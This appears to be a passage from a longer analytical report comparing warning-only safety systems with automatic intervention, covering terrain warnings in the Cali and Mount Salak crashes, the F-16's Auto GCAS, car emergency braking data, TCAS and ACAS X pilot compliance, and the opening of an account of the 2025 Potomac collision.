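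These systems, now generally called terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS), can warn about ground the aircraft has not reached. NTSC's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the one on the Sukhoi Superjet, which projects the flight path up to two minutes ahead and allows for how steeply the aircraft can climb. In straight flight it searches a narrow wedge, so that hills off to the side don't trigger it, and in a turn it searches the ground the turn will cross. This makes the system better at telling dangerous terrain from harmless terrain, rather than just quicker to warn about both.

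Accidents fell after both steps. Large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents of this kind a year before GPWS and about two a year by the mid-1970s, although counts that small are rough evidence. After the second step, the rate fell from about one accident in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million, according to Honeywell's *Backgrounder* (2014). Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* reports a sevenfold fall since 1998, with almost 99% of flights now carrying some form of terrain warning. Flight Safety Australia gives a higher rate for 2015, 0.15 per million departures, or about one in 7 million, with many of the accidents in regions that did not require the equipment. Honeywell sells the equipment, so Flight Safety Australia's figure may be the better guide to the worldwide rate.

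The warnings were only partly responsible for the sevenfold fall. Over the same decades, crews gained satellite navigation and moving map displays, controllers gained low-altitude alarms on their radar, and airlines trained pilots to challenge each other's mistakes. Crews who know where they are seldom need a terrain warning. Still, the fall was large, and it happened without anyone giving the warning system control of an airliner.

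### Cali, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, accepted a late offer of a straight-in approach to Cali, Colombia. As Sassofia's *Case Study American Airlines Flight 965 Controlled Flight into Terrain* (2026) describes, the pilots accidentally cleared the approach waypoints from the flight computer while changing the route. They then tried to select the Rozo beacon, which their paper charts labelled "R". Typing "R" brought up a different beacon near Bogotá, 150 miles away, and the autopilot turned east towards it, into a parallel valley. The pilots noticed the wrong heading and turned back, not realising a mountain was in the way. Approach radar did not cover the area, so no controller could see the mistake.

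The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounded 12 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, the crew was increasing thrust and pitch within two seconds. The aircraft gained 436 feet before it struck trees at the summit of a ridge. FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, an account by the US aviation regulator, notes that the warning system functioned normally and that only four of the 163 people on board survived.

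The crew had extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, and did not retract them for the climb. Colombia's official report estimated that retracting them one second into the escape could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point of impact, according to Knowledge's *American Airlines Flight 965*. The investigators could not reproduce the flight exactly in a simulator, so they could not be certain the aircraft would have cleared the trees. It was climbing at about 100 feet per second at the end, which is 150 feet in a second and a half, so a slightly earlier warning might also have been enough.

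Afterwards the NTSB asked the FAA to require newly certified airliners to retract their speedbrakes automatically during terrain escapes. This would automate the one step that the crew forgot, while the pilots would still decide whether to climb. Designers can therefore automate only part of a response.

### Mount Salak, 2012

By 2012, ground proximity warnings came much earlier. On 9 May that year, Sukhoi was demonstrating its new Superjet to potential customers near Jakarta, with 45 people on board. The crew asked to descend to 6,000 feet for landing and got permission, although the minimum safe altitude in that sector was 6,900 feet. Their chart showed little of the terrain, and cloud probably hid the mountain.

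Two minutes before the first warning, the captain switched on the terrain display to show it to a guest in the cockpit. The aircraft was turning through a north-easterly heading, towards flat ground. The captain said there was no problem with terrain at that moment, and the guest agreed that it was flat. While they went on to discuss fuel consumption, the aircraft stopped turning, on a heading the captain had selected earlier, and flew towards Mount Salak. The pilots apparently thought it was still circling.

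The recorders show what happened next:

| Seconds after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2 to 8 | "Avoid terrain", six times; the co-pilot asks what it is |
| 10 | The captain switches the terrain warning off and suggests a database problem |
| 24 | Last moment for a successful escape, according to simulator tests |
| 31 | A separate system warns that the landing gear is not down; a brief movement of the stick disconnects the autopilot |
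| 38 | Impact |

Everyone on board died. Test pilots from the manufacturer and a Russian research institute ran the simulations and presumably knew what was coming, so a surprised crew might have had less than 24 seconds to respond. But the captain switched the warning off with 14 of the 24 seconds left.

He must have been familiar with the system, since he was the lead test pilot for its certification and had taken part in nine test flights of the terrain function, totalling almost 24 hours. He also had some reason to suspect a database error. According to the system's manual, some runways produced false terrain alerts, and pilots could switch off the forward-looking function if they doubted it. But the manual also required immediate action on a red warning, and a climb would have disrupted a demonstration flight very little.

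When the warning sounded, the cockpit displays automatically showed a solid red area one to three nautical miles ahead. The captain could have compared it with the chart or asked the controller about it, but switching off the system removed both the red area and the spoken warning. The laboratory experiments found that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them, and pilots are less likely to check a warning if silencing it also removes the evidence for it.

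The controller did not help the crew. His radar could have warned him of an aircraft below a safe altitude, but nobody had entered terrain data for the area around Mount Salak. He was handling 14 aircraft without an assistant or supervisor, and his display wrongly listed the Superjet as a military Sukhoi.

The crew at Cali believed the warning but had only 12 seconds in all, and ran out of time. The crew at Mount Salak had 24 usable seconds, but the captain used 10 of them to conclude that the warning was wrong. Extending a warning from 12 seconds to 38 helps only if the pilot climbs first and investigates afterwards.

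### Automatic recovery in the F-16

Flight into terrain accounts for 75% of fatalities in the F-16 fighter, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots originally had only warnings, which were of little use in two of the most dangerous situations.

A pilot who loses consciousness cannot respond to a spoken warning. This can happen in a hard turn, when blood drains from the head towards the legs. Occasionally a voice does wake the pilot. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 that fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet in December 2025 with its pilot unconscious. A pilot in another aircraft called him repeatedly over the radio, and he woke in time to pull up. The same article lists two earlier Taiwanese pilots, in 2020 and 2022, who lost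 consciousness and died.

The other is disorientation. A pilot in cloud or darkness may hear the warning, believe it and still do the wrong thing. Pulling back on the stick raises the nose when the aircraft is upright, but if the pilot is upside down without knowing it, the same pull steers the aircraft into the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, deals with both by flying the recovery itself. It continuously predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares that path with stored terrain data. When the escape is about to become impossible, it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The designers made it wait this long because fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that interfered with ordinary flying would soon be switched off.

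A rough calculation shows how much the delay helps. If an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ and pulls out at n times the force of gravity, the height it loses in the pull is about

v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an upright F-16 diving at 450 knots (760 feet per second) and 30 degrees, a pull of 5 g uses about 600 feet. The aircraft is also descending at 380 feet per second, so a pilot who takes two seconds to respond to a voice loses another 760 feet before the pull begins. A warning would have to sound at about 1,360 feet to give the same protection as an automatic pull-up at 600 feet.

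Suppose a pilot on a practice attack plans to pull out at 1,000 feet. The warning would sound on every pass, even though the pilot has the dive under control, while the automatic system would never act. A pilot still diving at 600 feet almost certainly has no plan to recover, so waiting removes most nuisance activations without better sensors. A warning-only system can't wait that long, because it has to leave time for the pilot to respond.

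A pilot who is awake can override the recovery, normally by holding a switch on the control stick. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot to provide protection. If the pilot does nothing, an aircraft with only a warning system hits the ground, but one with Auto GCAS climbs.

AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, but its count is undated, so the current total may be higher. In some of these cases, it is fairly clear what the pilot would have done without the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who had lost consciousness in a training manoeuvre when the system rolled his aircraft upright. AFRL also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, but that is a developer's estimate of its potential, and the count of saved pilots is not enough to confirm it.

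The system took a long time to earn this much trust. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research, with flight tests on an F-16 beginning in 2009. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and in September 2026 Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy would begin installing it. Israel is also buying it for its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

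Taiwan's F-16s needed a special version of Auto GCAS because of their older flight controls. The air force expects to finish installing it by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Pressure to hurry grew after an F-16 disappeared off Taiwan in January 2026, but the air force has said a computer failure may have caused the crash. A former instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS depends on data from the mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed. An automatic system can cover for a pilot who is unable to act, but not if the fault that disables the aircraft also disables the system.

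### Warning and braking in cars

There is much more data on cars. Forward collision warning alerts a driver about to hit the vehicle in front, and automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes. In the main US studies, every car with automatic braking also had the warning, so comparing these cars with those that had only the warning shows what the ability to act adds.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), from a partnership of carmakers and the US government, compared cars with and without each system. To allow for differences in how much people drive, it also counted how often each group of cars was hit from behind, which a car's own front-facing system should not affect. The reductions in front-to-rear crashes appear below beside those from IIHS, a US research body funded by insurers, which studied cars in *Front crash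 prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) and trucks in *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020).

| Comparison | Warning alone | With automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| PARTS, cars, all crashes | 16% | 49% |
| PARTS, cars, injury crashes | 19% | 53% |
| IIHS, cars, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| IIHS, cars, injury crashes | 20% | 56% |
| IIHS, large trucks, all crashes | 44% | 41% |

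In cars, the warning alone delivered between a third and just over half of the total reduction. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives the newest estimates of overall effectiveness, based on 98 million vehicles. Cars with automatic braking had 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes, 55.3% fewer with moderate or worse injuries, and 41.8% fewer with serious or fatal ones. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for the 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for the 2021–2023 models, so braking systems have been improving. New cars with only a warning have become so rare that this study did not analyse them separately, and the direct comparison therefore relies on older cars.

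The method may make automatic braking look better than it is, because a car that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind, which would inflate the count that the analysts use to measure exposure. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (PARTS) reports that research using actual mileage found a 50% reduction, close to the 48% from the crash-based method. Any such error therefore seems small. The PARTS studies also record only whether the carmaker fitted a system, not whether the driver had left it on. If drivers switch off annoying warnings more often than they switch off automatic braking, part of the gap in the table comes from that difference.

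Lane systems show a similar pattern with smaller effects. In the 2025 study, lane departure warnings made no significant difference to single-vehicle road-departure crashes. Adding a system that steers the car back into its lane reduced these crashes by 5.3%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 9.2%. A separate NHTSA study estimated that steering assistance reduced fatal road-departure crashes by 24%, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 42%.

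The exception is a study of trucks, in which IIHS found that warnings prevented about as many rear-end crashes as automatic braking did. The study compared trucks from the same carriers, across 62 carriers and more than 2 billion miles. IIHS had not expected this result, and suggests that the drivers, the way they drive or the particular systems may differ. The data came from a video-based safety programme, so these were professional drivers whose employers could review their crashes. That may have made them more responsive to warnings, which would fit the evidence that people who feel personally accountable make fewer automation errors. This is only one study, though, and automatic braking may still make the remaining crashes less severe.

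### What withholding authority costs

The car figures suggest that much safety is lost by leaving the action to an ordinary driver, who may be looking at a phone when the warning sounds. Even more is lost when a pilot is unconscious. But truck drivers in the IIHS study did not do measurably worse with only a warning, and airlines' terrain accidents fell sevenfold with pilots still flying every escape. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the operator is able and ready to act. Where operators are alert and trained, a better sensor may prevent more accidents than letting the system take control would.

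The F-16's late pull-up would be hard to use on an airliner. A 5 g pull could injure passengers and would exceed the aircraft's design limits. By the formula above, a gentler pull of 1.5 g uses eight times as much height at the same speed and dive angle. An automatic system would therefore have to begin its escape much earlier, when the pilots might still be in control of the situation. This would bring back many of the nuisance activations that the F-16 avoids. An error in the terrain map would also matter more, because it would move the aircraft instead of only causing a false warning. Some airliners now fly collision avoidance instructions automatically, but these are for avoiding other aircraft, not terrain.

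Climbing and braking are also unusually safe responses. A needless climb generally wastes some fuel and time, and needless braking is usually harmless unless another car is close behind, so a designer can choose the action in advance and be right nearly every time. An operator facing rising pressure in a chemical plant, or a doctor with a deteriorating patient, must diagnose the problem before choosing among several responses, some of which could make things worse. The 49% reduction from automatic braking is good evidence for letting machines brake, but it doesn't show what letting them act would achieve where the right action is uncertain.

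## Collision avoidance instructions in the cockpit: TCAS and ACAS X

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence if air traffic control fails to keep them apart. A pilot who gets a terrain warning can nearly always climb, but another aircraft may be climbing too, so the two crews need instructions that send them in opposite directions. TCAS gives each crew a direction in a resolution advisory (RA) and normally leaves the flying to them. Radar records show what the aircraft did next, so analysts have been able to measure crews' responses on a large scale, as they have for few other warning-only systems.

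### How TCAS selects an instruction

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal that triggers replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing. The bearing is accurate enough for a traffic display but not for planning a turn, so TCAS gives only vertical instructions.

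TCAS estimates the time to closest approach, called tau, by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. When aircraft converge very slowly, tau can stay high even as they get dangerously close, so TCAS also applies a minimum distance.

The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" when tau falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also converging in height. This traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not to manoeuvre. The resolution advisory comes when tau falls to between 15 and 35 seconds. TCAS gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, a limit that mattered in the 2025 Potomac collision.

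TCAS selects a direction by projecting what would happen if the aircraft climbed and if it descended. It favours the direction that gives more vertical separation, preferably without crossing the other aircraft's altitude, and then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. The projection assumes that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds and accelerates the aircraft at a quarter of g until it reaches the required vertical rate, usually 1,500 feet per minute.

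This model can be used to estimate the effect of a delay. Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets an instruction to climb 25 seconds before closest approach. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react and about 3 more to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. By closest approach, the aircraft has gained about 460 feet. Each additional second of delay reduces that gain by 25 feet, so if the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the aircraft gains only about 335 feet.

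If both aircraft have TCAS and both crews comply, the separation roughly doubles, but only if the aircraft move in opposite vertical directions. The first system to select a direction therefore sends a message that rules out the same direction for the other. If both select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen an instruction, reverse it, or weaken it once the aircraft are far enough apart. It finishes by announcing "Clear of conflict".

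### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the area alone. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his display, and he noticed the conflict late.

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb advisory, but the controller, who could not see it, repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

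The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

A similar conflict had occurred over Japan seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, when the crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, and narrowly missed another airliner. When the Überlingen collision happened, Law was already preparing a review of seven incidents for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe (*ACAS Bulletin 1*, 2002). The first involved a controller's instruction opposite to a resolution advisory, and in five of the seven a poor response to an advisory had reduced safety.

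Crews had lacked a clear, shared procedure, so the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities decided that TCAS takes precedence over the controller, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that under the resulting procedure the crew follows the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, tells the controller about any deviation, and returns to the assigned level once clear of the conflict. The Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) repeats the obligation for Switzerland.

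The rule that pilots follow TCAS over a conflicting controller instruction is a good one, even though controllers usually have the wider view. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft directly and updates every second, while a controller works from slower radar and has to reach each crew by voice. TCAS is advisory in that it can't move the aircraft, but the rule gives pilots little formal discretion to refuse its instructions. The main exception is when following them would endanger the aircraft, such as when it is close to terrain. US practice also lets crews decline an advisory if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can keep clear of it.

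The other crew may not obey the rule, so engineers also changed the software. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), version 7.0 failed to reverse an instruction if two aircraft both climbed or both descended while staying within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not responding correctly and reverses the instruction to the other. It does so only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain. With version 7.1, the Boeing at Überlingen could have received an instruction to climb between 26 and 4 seconds before the collision.

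### How often pilots follow the instruction

An aircraft's transponder reports resolution advisories to ground radar stations. Drozdowski and Michalski (2021), in *What's going on up there?*, used these reports to compare TCAS instructions with each aircraft's response, over a year and more than nine million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace. Advisories occurred about once every 6,567 flight hours. Eight seconds after the first advisory in an encounter, only 38% of aircraft had reached the required vertical rate. Another 58% were responding too weakly or moving in the opposite direction, and the rest were responding too strongly.

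The full report, Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), shows that the eight-second test can penalise pilots who meet the ICAO standard. The standard allows five seconds to react, followed by a quarter-g manoeuvre, which changes the aircraft's vertical rate by about 480 feet per minute every second. At eight seconds, the pilot has been manoeuvring for three seconds and has changed the rate by about 1,450 feet per minute. If the aircraft was climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS told the pilot to level off, which was a typical rate, it is still climbing at 650 feet per minute, and the test can score that as flying the opposite way.

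The report therefore adds a second method that allows for the aircraft's initial vertical rate, the pilot's five-second response time and the standard acceleration. This method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical rate has changed in the wrong direction. The original method is A below, and the new one is B.

| Response | A, at 8 seconds | A, at 12 seconds | B, at 8 seconds | B, at 12 seconds |
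|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | not separate | not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The opposite responses nearly disappear under method B, so most of them probably came from pilots who were slow to level off. The original figure, reported by FlightGlobal and other outlets, that pilots flew a third of advisories the wrong way is much too alarming. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use method B to monitor their own crews. The totals for method B leave out level-off advisories that lasted less than 16 seconds, but adding them from the report's breakdown hardly changes the result, with 54.5% of advisories followed.

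Pilots' compliance was poor even when measured by Method B. They followed only about a third of instructions to climb or descend, which generally demand more than instructions to level off. Of 38 aircraft in level flight that received such an instruction, 24 showed no measurable response after eight seconds. A correct response was most urgent when TCAS had strengthened or reversed an instruction because the first one was not working, but pilots did not respond correctly to over half of these instructions.

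Pilots who had not responded by eight seconds rarely responded in the next four. At eight seconds, 63 aircraft showed no response to an instruction to climb or descend. The advisory ended within the next four seconds for 22 of them, and only one of the other 41 had begun to manoeuvre in the right direction by twelve seconds. The rise from 38% to 55% under method A therefore came mostly from aircraft that were already responding, and from short advisories dropping out of the sample.

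To see whether following the instructions helped, Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters where the aircraft came within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Among aircraft told to climb or descend, the seven that complied under method B passed with an average of about 460 feet of vertical separation, compared with about 280 feet for the 26 that did not respond. The difference is in the expected direction, but seven cases are very few, and nobody knows how close each pair would have come without TCAS.

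EUROCONTROL's 2017 study, which used an online survey of pilots instead of radar data, had put non-compliance at only 11%. Of the 3,800 pilots who responded, 1,321 said how many advisories they had received in the past five years, for a total of at least 2,048. Among them, 194 said they had been unable to follow at least one advisory or had not followed it precisely. Only 139 of the 194 said how many advisories this applied to, so the analysts assumed the other 55 fit the same pattern and estimated a total of about 229, or 11%.

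A pilot who climbed too slowly may sincerely remember following the instruction, so the survey probably misses most of the weak responses that radar detects. A pilot who ignored the instruction may also prefer not to report it. Pilots said they did not manoeuvre at all in 46% of the advisories they did not follow, or about 5% of all advisories. The radar figure is 9%, so the two sources differ much less on this measure than on overall non-compliance, where the figures are 11% and 58%. EUROCONTROL also cites older data showing 35% non-compliance, and keyword searches of incident databases that found as little as 1%. Most of this spread depends on what each study counted as following an advisory and on who did the counting.

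The survey is more useful for explaining why pilots did not comply. Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason, 45% said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it visually. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% were close to the ground. Only six, or about 5%, said they did not trust TCAS. The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory experiments may still contribute, but most pilots receive an advisory less than once in five years, so they have little opportunity to learn from false ones.

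Seeing the other aircraft can mislead a crew, even though it gives them information that TCAS lacks and so seems to justify leaving the decision to them. In one EUROCONTROL case, the crew of a BAe 125 business jet on approach could see a small Cessna ahead and ignored an instruction to climb because they did not realise that the Cessna was also descending. TCAS reversed the instruction after 13 seconds, and the aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Climbing at once would have given them more than 250 feet of vertical separation. The Cessna's pilot did not see the jet until the last moment. A crew may also be looking at the wrong aircraft, as the pilots' association IFALPA warned in its response to the radar study.

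Pilots also failed to follow advisories at high altitudes, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time, so visual contact doesn't explain every case. Many of the advisories were also of doubtful value. About 65% were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically gives when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS has no information about the assigned altitude, so it projects that the aircraft will continue past it and gives a nuisance alarm to a pilot who was about to level off anyway.

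The wording of an instruction also matters. Before version 7.1, the most common advisory, which made up as much as two-thirds of the total, was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It meant that pilots should slow their climb or descent but didn't say so, and some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off", a simple change that states the required manoeuvre.

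### ACAS X and the model of the pilot

TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over many years. ACAS X replaces those rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. The designers specify how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome is, and the computer works out the best instruction for each situation. The US FAA has funded ACAS X since 2008 as a successor to TCAS II, the current generation.

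The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a sequence of situations, called states, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The state in the basic vertical logic has five variables:

- the height of the other aircraft relative to one's own
- one's own vertical rate
- the other aircraft's vertical rate
- the time until the aircraft come close horizontally
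- the advisory now in force, which also affects how the pilot is likely to be flying

The possible actions are the different advisories and staying silent. A near collision has a very large cost. An advisory has a small one, with extra costs for reversing it, strengthening it or sending an aircraft through the other's altitude. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

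Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward, with penalties counted as negative rewards. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there, which is the largest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′. The sum covers every possible next state. The computer starts at the closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time.

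In a simple invented example, another aircraft is climbing towards the pilot's altitude and is 35 seconds from closest approach. In each five-second step, it has a 50% chance of levelling off as planned, which ends the danger. If it never levels off, the two aircraft will collide unless the pilot starts to manoeuvre at least 10 seconds before closest approach. The penalty is 1 for an advisory and 1,000 for a collision.

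With 10 seconds left, it is too late for an advisory. The other aircraft has two more chances to level off, so the risk of collision is 25% and the expected cost is 250. With 15 seconds left, waiting leads to that state half the time, so it costs 125. If pilots always begin to manoeuvre within five seconds, an advisory now costs 1 and prevents the collision. With 20 seconds left, waiting costs only 0.5, because there is a 50% chance that the other aircraft will level off and make an advisory unnecessary. The best policy is therefore to wait until 15 seconds before closest approach to issue an advisory.

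Now suppose that pilots have only a 50% chance of beginning the manoeuvre in each five-second step. The expected costs become:

| Seconds left | Advise now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.24 | 0.99 | Wait |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.45 | Advise |
| 25 | 4.91 | 8.31 | Advise |
| 20 | 16.6 | 31.8 | Advise |
| 15 | 63.5 | 125 | Advise |
| 10 | 251 | 250 | Too late |

With these slow pilots, the best time to advise is now 30 seconds before closest approach. In 10,000 such encounters, advising at 30 seconds would produce 5,000 advisories and about 5 collisions, compared with 625 advisories and 39 collisions if the system waited until 15 seconds. Only 78 of the encounters would end in collision without any advisories, so nearly all of the extra advisories would be unnecessary.

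Pilots who never respond have the opposite effect on timing. An advisory does nothing for them, so it helps less on average, as in the threshold rule when operators act on fewer warnings. If three in four pilots ignored every advisory and the rest were slow, the best time would move back to 25 seconds. If all pilots ignored advisories, the best choice under this calculation would be to issue none. A designer has to know whether pilots are slow or not responding, and an average compliance rate doesn't show this. Of the 41 aircraft that had not responded after eight seconds, only one had begun to by twelve, which suggests that the model needs both kinds of pilot.

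The calculation also treats the pilots' behaviour as fixed, although the policy may change it. If half the pilots in the example learned to ignore advisories because most of the 5,000 were unnecessary, advising at 30 seconds would leave about 42 collisions, slightly more than the 39 from advising late. The penalty assigned to an advisory has to account for this loss of trust, and setting it requires data on how pilots react to nuisance advisories over the years.

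The real table covers far more combinations of height, speed and time, but the aircraft's computer only has to look up the values. Because its sensors are imperfect, the computer calculates a probability for each state the aircraft might be in, uses these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the table's values for each action, and selects the action with the best average. Adapting the system to a new use mostly means calculating a new table. EUROCONTROL lists versions for closely spaced parallel approaches, where ordinary advisories would often be a nuisance, and for drones, which can also turn to avoid a collision.

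EUROCONTROL expected ACAS X to improve safety while giving fewer unnecessary advisories, but its outline gives no figures for either. Both are possible because the table can use information about probable flight paths that a fixed tau limit does not include. Simulated gains also depend on how pilots are assumed to respond. A test in which every pilot starts to respond after five seconds would overstate the benefit in airspace where pilots respond properly to only about a third of instructions to climb or descend. A table of numbers is also harder to explain to a pilot than a rule, though engineers can search it for bad instructions before any aircraft uses it.

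### Letting the autopilot fly the instruction

Pilots have traditionally had to disconnect the autopilot and fly a resolution advisory by hand. Airbus offers an alternative in which the autopilot flies the advisory while the crew monitors. This function gives TCAS control authority, which the pilots can take back at any time, so TCAS is no longer a warning-only system when the function is in use. If the autopilot is off, according to Botargues in *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode*, crossbars appear on the display, and the pilot only has to keep them centred to reach the right vertical rate.

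The autopilot aims for a vertical rate 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS permits. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, it starts to respond within three to five seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g, about what the standards assume of a pilot. Its advantage is that it does this every time, while radar shows that many pilots fall short of this. It should also prevent excessive manoeuvres, which can injure passengers or cause a conflict with a third aircraft. After considering many possibilities, the 2017 EUROCONTROL study found only one way for a crew to limit the harm from an advisory not followed correctly, which was to use this autopilot function.

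Crews seem willing to use it. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that, in an analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. But advisories are rare. At the European rate, and assuming eight hours per flight, that many flights would produce only about 160 advisories. The 91% figure also comes from the manufacturer, and it measures whether pilots accept the function rather than whether the function prevents collisions.

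The function comes with every A350 and A380 but spread slowly to the A320 family and A330. In 2021, only slightly more than 30% of those aircraft had it active, although many others already had the necessary equipment. The radar study found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. This is mild evidence against the function having a very large effect on compliance, but the study did not separate aircraft that had the function from those that did not.

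Some pilots objected from the start. When Check Airman (2006) asked a pilots' forum for comments on the plan in *Automatic TCAS Resolutions for Airbus*, one anonymous poster replied that the autopilot often performed poorly and was a strange choice for a last-minute, life-saving manoeuvre. The poster also saw the plan as a way to reduce pilots' responsibilities, skills and pay. These are weak sources, but the worry about skills is reasonable. Crews still have to fly the manoeuvre by hand when the automatic function is unavailable, and they would get even less practice at something they already do rarely and often badly. Airbus wants crews to train for both procedures and notes that training programmes recommend practising at least every three years.

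A more serious objection is that an autopilot would carry out a bad TCAS instruction, which may occur if, for example, the other aircraft is transmitting a wrong altitude. But since Überlingen, pilots too are supposed to follow the instruction within five seconds, and they can rarely detect such an error in that time. Automation therefore removes less protection here than it would for a doctor or a plant operator, who is free to refuse advice and has longer to examine it. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot if they see that the manoeuvre is making things worse.

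Airbus also uses the autopilot to prevent nuisance advisories. If a traffic advisory sounds when the aircraft has almost reached its assigned altitude, another function reduces the vertical speed early, so that TCAS no longer predicts a conflict and does not instruct the crew to level off. This function accounts for the assigned altitude, which TCAS does not, without delaying warnings about real danger.

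Reliable responses could also let designers delay advisories. In the invented example, pilots who always respond within five seconds need only 625 advisories to avoid every collision, while slow pilots still have about 5 collisions even with 5,000 advisories. An autopilot that responds that reliably would allow later advisories, much as automatic recovery lets the F-16 wait until the last moment. But a table has to suit the crews who will use it, and a late advisory that is safe with the autopilot on would be dangerous for a crew flying by hand.

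## The conflict alert before the 2025 Potomac collision

Air traffic controllers have their own collision warning, the conflict alert, which marks two aircraft on the radar display that may come too close to each other. Unlike a resolution advisory, it doesn't tell anyone what to do. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a conflict alert sounded in the tower at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport 26 seconds before an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The controller noticed the alert and responded, but his response did not separate the aircraft.

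### The last half minute

One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, on separate radio frequencies. Pilots on both frequencies could hear him, but the two crews could not hear each other. About two minutes before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), he told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes pilots responsible for watching another aircraft and keeping clear of it. The controller approved the request.

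The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. The helicopter crew had also missed the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. If they had heard it, they would have known that the jet was turning towards a different runway.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert begins, with the aircraft about 1.6 miles apart; the controller is talking to another helicopter |
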